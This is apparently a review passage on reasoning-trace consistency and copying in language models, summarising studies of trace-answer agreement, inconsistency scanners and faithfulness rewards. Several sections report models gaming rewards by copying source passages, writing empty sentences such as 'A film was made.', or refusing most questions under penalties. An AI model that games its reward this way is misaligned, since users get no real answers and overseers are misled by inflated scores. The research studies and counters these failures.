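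| Training | Trace and answer agree, MathVista | Trace and answer agree, MMVU | Same answer after shuffling, MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| Then rewards for correct and stable answers | 87.5% | 82.8% | 74.6% |

Agreement fell by 3.9 points on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, and by 2.6 on MMVU. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found a decline, but of only five responses out of 100. Scores on the shuffling test improved after the same training. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores before training to traces that end with phrases such as "the answer is (C)", which mislead the model once C stands for a different answer.

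Their remedy, shown in the last row, has the model answer a second time during training, with the options shuffled and its trace unchanged. The model gets the full reward only if both answers are correct. This restored the agreement between traces and answers and raised average accuracy slightly, from 61.5% to 63.7% on the video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% in mathematics.

A later study gives only weak support to the idea that rewarding answers alone increases contradictions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models in a similar way and examined their visible responses rather than hidden traces. Needless repetition rose by more than ten points in both models, but contradictions rose only from 13.0% to 13.8% of responses in one and from 9.7% to 9.9% in the other. Adding small penalties for repetition, contradiction and two other faults reduced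 repetition to well below its starting level, but contradictions fell in one model and rose in the other.

### Scanning finished transcripts

Safety researchers often read reasoning traces to judge why a model behaved as it did, which makes less sense if the trace and the answer disagree. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner for such cases. Researchers who study reasoning often call a trace "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is different from agreeing with an input. Testing that kind of faithfulness requires experiments on the model. Checking whether the trace supports the answer is simpler and requires only the finished text.

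The scanner gives a language model a list of definitions and has it apply them in a fixed order. Santano tested it on 60 transcripts, most of the inconsistent ones made by editing real transcripts. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the scanner reached an overall F1 of 0.82, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71. The results varied greatly by type:

| Type of inconsistency | Meaning | Test cases | F1 |
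|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The trace doesn't engage with the question | 4 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues for incompatible conclusions | 5 | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent | 4 | 0.67 |
| Reasoning reversal | The trace concludes one thing and the answer another | 7 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores points raised in the trace | 7 | 0.78 |
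| Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to support the answer | 5 | 0.83 |

The scanner labelled none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning as contradictory, although it may have flagged some under another heading. Santano suggests that the edited examples may have been too subtle, or that contradiction is too much a matter of degree. Five cases are too few to settle this, but the overall score is clearly a poor guide to how well the scanner detects contradictions within a trace.

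Santano then ran the scanner on transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. It flagged between 0% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. The zeros all came from a test with a single sample, and the lowest nonzero rate was about 1%. Most flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning, so the range greatly overstates how often the models contradicted themselves. In one flagged case, DeepSeek had answered a yes-or-no question without any visible reasoning.

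The highest rate, 26%, was for Gemini on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. In its summarised reasoning about a computer configuration file, Gemini first leaned towards pretraining and then towards evaluation, but it answered pretraining. This apparent contradiction may not be real, because Gemini's interface provides only a summary of its reasoning. The full trace may have contained another change of mind, or much more reasoning than the "perfunctory" summaries show.

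### Contradiction or correction

A trace that tries one idea and then rejects it contains two incompatible statements, yet the model has done nothing wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 separate this from a contradiction that the model leaves standing. PatternEval, the benchmark in the study by Wang and colleagues, counts two passages as a contradiction only if all of these conditions hold:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
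- They refer to the same time and conditions and use the same way of measuring.
- They can't both be true.
- The response neither withdraws one of them nor presents it as a mere alternative.

Applied to the Mill Lane footbridge, these conditions give the following results:

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| "It opened in 1962. … It opened in 1974." | Unresolved contradiction |
| "It opened in 1962. No, the records give 1974." | Open correction |
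| "It probably opened in 1962, though 1974 is possible." | Hedge |
| "The footway opened in 1962 and the cycle lane in 1974." | Different objects |
| "It opened in 1962," when the true year is 1974 | Factual error only |

PatternEval counts an open correction in the final response as a fault, but classifies it as exposed deliberation rather than contradiction. The user should see only the result of the model's reconsideration.

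Even with these rules, contradictions are difficult for language models to detect. Wang and colleagues compared several models with human annotators on 2,500 responses. The models reached an F1 of 90% to 95% for exposed deliberation but only 56% to 63% for contradiction. The model they chose as the judge had the highest F1 for contradiction, but human annotators found contradictions in only 54% of the responses it flagged.

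That judge rarely found contradictions in the final responses of newer models. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 0.75% when it answered directly and 0.14% when it reasoned first. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 1.18% and 0.44%. But the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, contradicted itself in 27% of direct answers and 34% of answers after reasoning. The benchmark has 2,415 questions, so 0.14% is only three or four responses. Because the questions are about images and were chosen to provoke failures, the rates don't show how these models would do in a 9,000-word story.

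*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to reasoning traces. In its 27 datasets, models must find the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. A language model then divides each trace into steps and marks unresolved contradictions and backtracking separately. A step contains an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts its claim and the model that wrote the trace never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. A step counts as backtracking if that model explicitly recognises an earlier error and changes direction.

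Both were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. For backtracking, the difference was clearest near the middle of the trace. Openly correcting a contradiction is better than leaving it uncorrected, but it may also be a sign that the problem is hard for the model. Backtracking was very rare in some models. GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in only one of 684 traces.

The difference in unresolved contradictions was present from the first steps, and Salimi and colleagues call it the earliest sign of an eventual error. However, their definition marks the earlier of the two conflicting steps, and there is no conflict until the model writes the later one. Software that monitors a trace as the model writes it could not use this signal until then.

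The judge may also have applied the label loosely. The paper's example of an unresolved contradiction is a mystery about a stolen book, in which GPT-5.6-Luna settles on the wrong suspect in its first sentence and interprets all later evidence to fit. That is a premature conclusion, but no two statements in the trace contradict each other. The researchers reviewed random samples of the judge's decisions but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

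## Copying in reasoning models and under faithfulness rewards, 2019 to 2026

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so a model learns to copy its input when copying is an easy way to score well, even if it has never seen a copied target.

### Summaries that people preferred

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit:

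1. Paid labellers read a text and chose the best of four summaries.
2. Another network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
3. GPT-2 wrote summaries, and training raised the probability of those that the reward model scored highly.

To keep GPT-2 from drifting too far from ordinary language, they subtracted a penalty, known as a KL penalty, from the reward model's score r:

total reward = r − β × log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

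Here p is the current model's probability for the summary, p₀ is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The models trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy.

| Training | Whole sentences copied (Reddit, news) | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
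|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2's own | – | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human preferences | 71%, 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries, then preferences | 6%, 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The labels rewarded copying because labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy that didn't mention copying. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

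Accuracy doesn't fully explain the labellers' choices, though. They preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also chose the first three sentences of the text over the model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is much quicker than checking facts, and admit they didn't notice this during training.

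The models that copied most never trained on the datasets' human-written summaries, so noisy targets can't explain the result. Training models on those summaries beforehand greatly reduced copying.

### A faithfulness score as the reward

Faithfulness detectors are now cheap enough to replace human labellers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The models' reward was the share of sentences in an answer that a MiniCheck-family checker judged the passages to support. Detectors score copied text more favourably, which is already a problem in evaluation, so using them as a reward gives models an incentive to copy.

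They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. Otherwise, they call it authored. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, then

reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences that the open model Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At these rates, an answer with no copied sentences earns 0.847 on average, one with half its sentences copied earns 0.903, and one copied entirely earns 0.958. Copying more raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable. The checker is right to accept more of the copies, since human annotators working on another collection found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and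 12.2% of those the model wrote itself.

Training Qwen3.5-9B with this reward gave these results on ASQA:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
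| With a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

A sentence is empty if the checker would accept it given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table gives the share of supported authored sentences that are empty.

With the reward alone, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied and instead raised its reward with vague sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, although it included the expected answer only 0.5% of the time.

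The defences mostly replaced copying with refusals. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With a copy penalty just large enough to cancel the average gain from copying, the model began to decline most questions. The last row shows direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, here the one with more supported sentences. Copying increased even when both answers in every pair contained the same amount of copying, though only to 44.9%.

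### Credit for authored sentences only

The training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the problem because it gives every part of a response the same advantage, which reinforces a copied sentence whenever the rest of the answer scores well. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of those that were authored, informative and supported.

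Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately, a method they call Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied or empty, or if the checker's probability p that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Any other sentence gets

credit = 1 − log p / log 0.5

which is 0.85 for p = 0.9 and 1 for p = 1. The method then calculates an advantage for each sentence as GRPO does for whole responses, comparing its credit with those of all the sentences in eight sampled answers to the same question.

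Suppose the question is "Why is the Mill Lane footbridge closed?", the earlier news item is the only passage, and the sampled answers contain four sentences in total.

| Sentence | Supported | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. | Yes, but copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| The footbridge is closed. | Yes, but empty | 0 | −0.58 |
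| The bridge opened in 1962. | No | 0 | −0.58 |
| Damage to the supports forced the closure. | Yes (p = 0.9) | 0.85 | 1.73 |

The ordinary faithfulness reward would score the first two sentences as highly as the last, whereas the new method makes only the last more probable.

The researchers tested four models on five collections of questions, three of which they had not used in training. A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the authored sentences. The median reduction in their error rate was 38%, and the median increase in supported authored sentences per answer was 46%. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five collections:

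| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Faithfulness reward, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Faithfulness reward, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence scores without the copy and emptiness tests | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

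The copy penalty has the lowest error rate only because the model refuses to answer four out of five questions. The fourth row shows that scoring sentences separately isn't enough to stop copying.

Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. For Llama-3.1-8B on one collection, they judged 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the new model's, a reduction of a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and collection show a reduction of 38%. Two language models compared whole answers and rated the new model's about as good as the original's.

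Like other overlap measures, the copy test can miss close paraphrases, but the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. A more serious weakness is that the method gives no credit for justified refusals. Where the original model had rightly declined to answer, Gemma usually chose the refusal over the new model's answer. The method also does not address self-contradiction, since two incompatible sentences can both earn credit if the passages disagree.

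### Copying inside reasoning traces

Copying in a reasoning trace need not spoil the final answer, but it uses up tokens that the model could spend on reasoning. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured it with the overlap rate. For a trace of m tokens there are m − n + 1 sequences of n consecutive tokens, and

overlap rate = sequences of n tokens in the trace that also occur in the prompt / (m − n + 1)

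If the prompt is the footbridge news item and the trace is "The bridge closed on 3 March", two of the trace's four three-word sequences, "closed on 3" and "on 3 March", also appear in the prompt, so the overlap rate is 50%.

The researchers tested seven reasoning models on GSM-Infinite, which hides arithmetic problems of 10 to 20 steps in long numerical descriptions. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the overlap rate for three-token sequences ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate was higher for every model at 64,000 tokens, rising to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

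Some of this rise may be accidental, because a longer prompt contains more short sequences for a trace to match. Ten-token sequences are much less likely to match by chance, but with a 64,000-token prompt, 52.7% of those in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also came from the prompt.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. The table combines results for problems of all lengths, using ten-token sequences and 64,000-token prompts.

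| Overlap rate | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| Above 0.6 | 16 | 0% |

Traces averaged about 21,000 tokens when the overlap rate was below 0.4 and more than 58,000 at the highest rates. But the model did best with a moderate amount of copying, and the last row contains only 16 of the 1,050 problems.

Harder problems might cause both more copying and more mistakes. To test this, Fang and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of steps they required. Accuracy fell sharply above an overlap rate of 0.4 in every group, so the number of steps doesn't explain the pattern. Other kinds of difficulty still could, since a model that cannot find the relevant facts may start copying because it is already failing.

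In some cases, copying clearly prevents an answer. One task asked for the three most frequent made-up words in a long list. Before the researchers trained it, the model copied the list until it had used up its 16,384 tokens, with an overlap rate of 97.6%. After training with rewards for correct answers, it stopped copying but repeated a single word until the tokens ran out. Copying may therefore be one form of a more general tendency to get stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 was also less accurate when it copied more, although its traces didn't get longer, so running out of tokens doesn't fully explain the errors.

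### Relevant and irrelevant text

GSM-Infinite records which parts of each prompt the model needs to solve the problem. Fang and colleagues could therefore calculate how selectively each model copied:

grounding ratio = overlap rate with relevant text / overlap rate with irrelevant text

If 12% of a trace's ten-token sequences match relevant text and 4% match irrelevant text, the ratio is 3. Correct traces had higher ratios than incorrect ones for six of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied too little for the ratio to be informative.

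They then built this distinction into a reward called GEAR:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × overlap rate with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap rate with irrelevant text

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the overlap rates use three-token sequences. A correct response with overlap rates of 0.2 for relevant text and 0.1 for irrelevant text earns a reward of 0.99. If the rate for irrelevant text rises to 0.6, the reward falls to 0.84.

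The training set contained 3,200 problems with known relevant passages. For ordinary documents, the researchers chose a few passages first and had a language model write a question about them, so they knew which text was relevant. These are the average scores for Qwen3.5-9B on four other benchmarks, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 68.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 78.5 |
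| With only the bonus for relevant text added | 73.4 |
| With only the penalty for irrelevant text added | 72.0 |
| With both added | 81.3 |

GEAR raised the average score on five benchmarks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens from 70.2 to 74.8. This 4.6-point gain was the largest. Two bigger Qwen models gained 2.8 and 2.1 points.

The penalty alone made the model worse. The bonus alone also did harm, because a model can get it by copying everything. On a retrieval benchmark, it more than doubled the length of one of the larger models' traces. The combined reward cut that model's overlap rate on the same benchmark from 35.7% to 27.0% and shortened its traces by about a quarter.

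These experiments are better evidence of cause than the correlations because the researchers changed the incentive and accuracy changed with it. They don't completely isolate the effect of copying, since training can also change how a model reasons, but they support the view that accuracy depends on what the model copies as well as how much.

### Copying that helps

Many reasoning models begin a trace by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in 71% to 86% of traces from three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To test whether restating helps, they took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them in half, and had the model continue either directly or after the inserted phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:".

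| Model | Correct, continued directly | Correct, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (no reasoning training) | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Both branches started from the same half-finished trace, so the phrase caused the difference. It is less clear that repeating the question caused it, because no branch had a different interruption, such as "let me check my work". Training on traces that restate the question, rather than on the same traces without the restatement, raised GSM8K scores by about three points for two Qwen models but lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 80.5% to 78.2% under strict marking.

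*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) suggests that repeating a prompt might help because a language model processes each word without access to later ones. When the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy to process every word in the second. When models answered without reasoning, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral to slightly positive, perhaps because those models often repeat the request on their own.

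Exact quotation can also help with long documents. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has the model quote relevant text word for word before reasoning from it, and identifies finding that evidence as the decisive bottleneck. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, reward quotations directly:

reward for a quotation = 1 − (loss given the question and document / loss without them)

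A separate small model calculates the losses. If a quotation has an average loss of 3.0 per token without the document and 0.3 with it, the reward is 0.9. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 36.2% on LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, compared with 32.8% when only correct answers were rewarded. For a four-billion-parameter model, the scores were 35.4% and 30.4%. However, the formula may also give high rewards to irrelevant quotations, because any text copied exactly from the document is easy to predict from it.

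*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for copying. In a collection of answers by six language models, the models that copied more from the supplied text hallucinated less. The researchers therefore trained models to prefer answers with high coverage and density, the opposite of what Pham and colleagues did. They started from only 365 questions and used several filters to keep the preferred answers relevant and fluent.

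The main test was FaithEval, which uses documents designed to contradict common knowledge. The new models gave the document's answer to about 90% of the questions, 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points more than the best alternative method. The test measures answers rather than faithfulness scores, so the checkers' tendency to score copied text higher can't explain the gain. Accuracy also rose on documents without such contradictions, from 84.5% to 94.4% on the harder questions.

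FaithEval rewards a model for trusting a document that is wrong. Long and colleagues warn that their models may reproduce incorrect or biased sources. Their strictest method for writing training answers, which only selected and reordered source sentences, also tended to make the answers less fluent.

Copying is useful when it gives the reader a quotation to check or the model particular facts it needs. Pham and colleagues accept that a plain faithfulness reward works where users want exact quotations. It works badly when the user wants an explanation or synthesis and the reward scores a copied sentence just as highly.

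### Rewards compared with noisy targets

In the experiments on summaries and retrieved passages, rewards encouraged copying, not noisy targets, so cleaning training targets would not have helped.

Neither log loss nor a faithfulness reward distinguishes copying from doing the task. Log loss treats a copied target as correct, and a faithfulness reward treats a copied sentence as well supported. In both cases, a simple quality score can hide the copying or even improve because of it.

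They differ in how far they push the model. With noisy targets, log loss teaches the model to copy about as often as the data do, and search may then add more copies. A reward has no such natural stopping point. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

p₀(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training to the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^2.5, or about 12. If copied answers made up 10% of the original model's output and their reward was 0.1 higher than that of the rest, they would make up about 58% at the optimum. Real training may stop earlier or result in an easier shortcut, as it did when the KL penalty led to refusals.

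The origin of copying in reasoning traces is less certain. Fang and colleagues found it in already released models and did not trace it to any stage of training. In their experiments with one of the larger Qwen models, rewarding correct answers lowered the overlap rate slightly on one benchmark, from 36.9% to 35.7%, and raised it on another, from 24.9% to 27.2%. This reward doesn't penalise copying when the final answer is right, but the results don't show that it causes copying.
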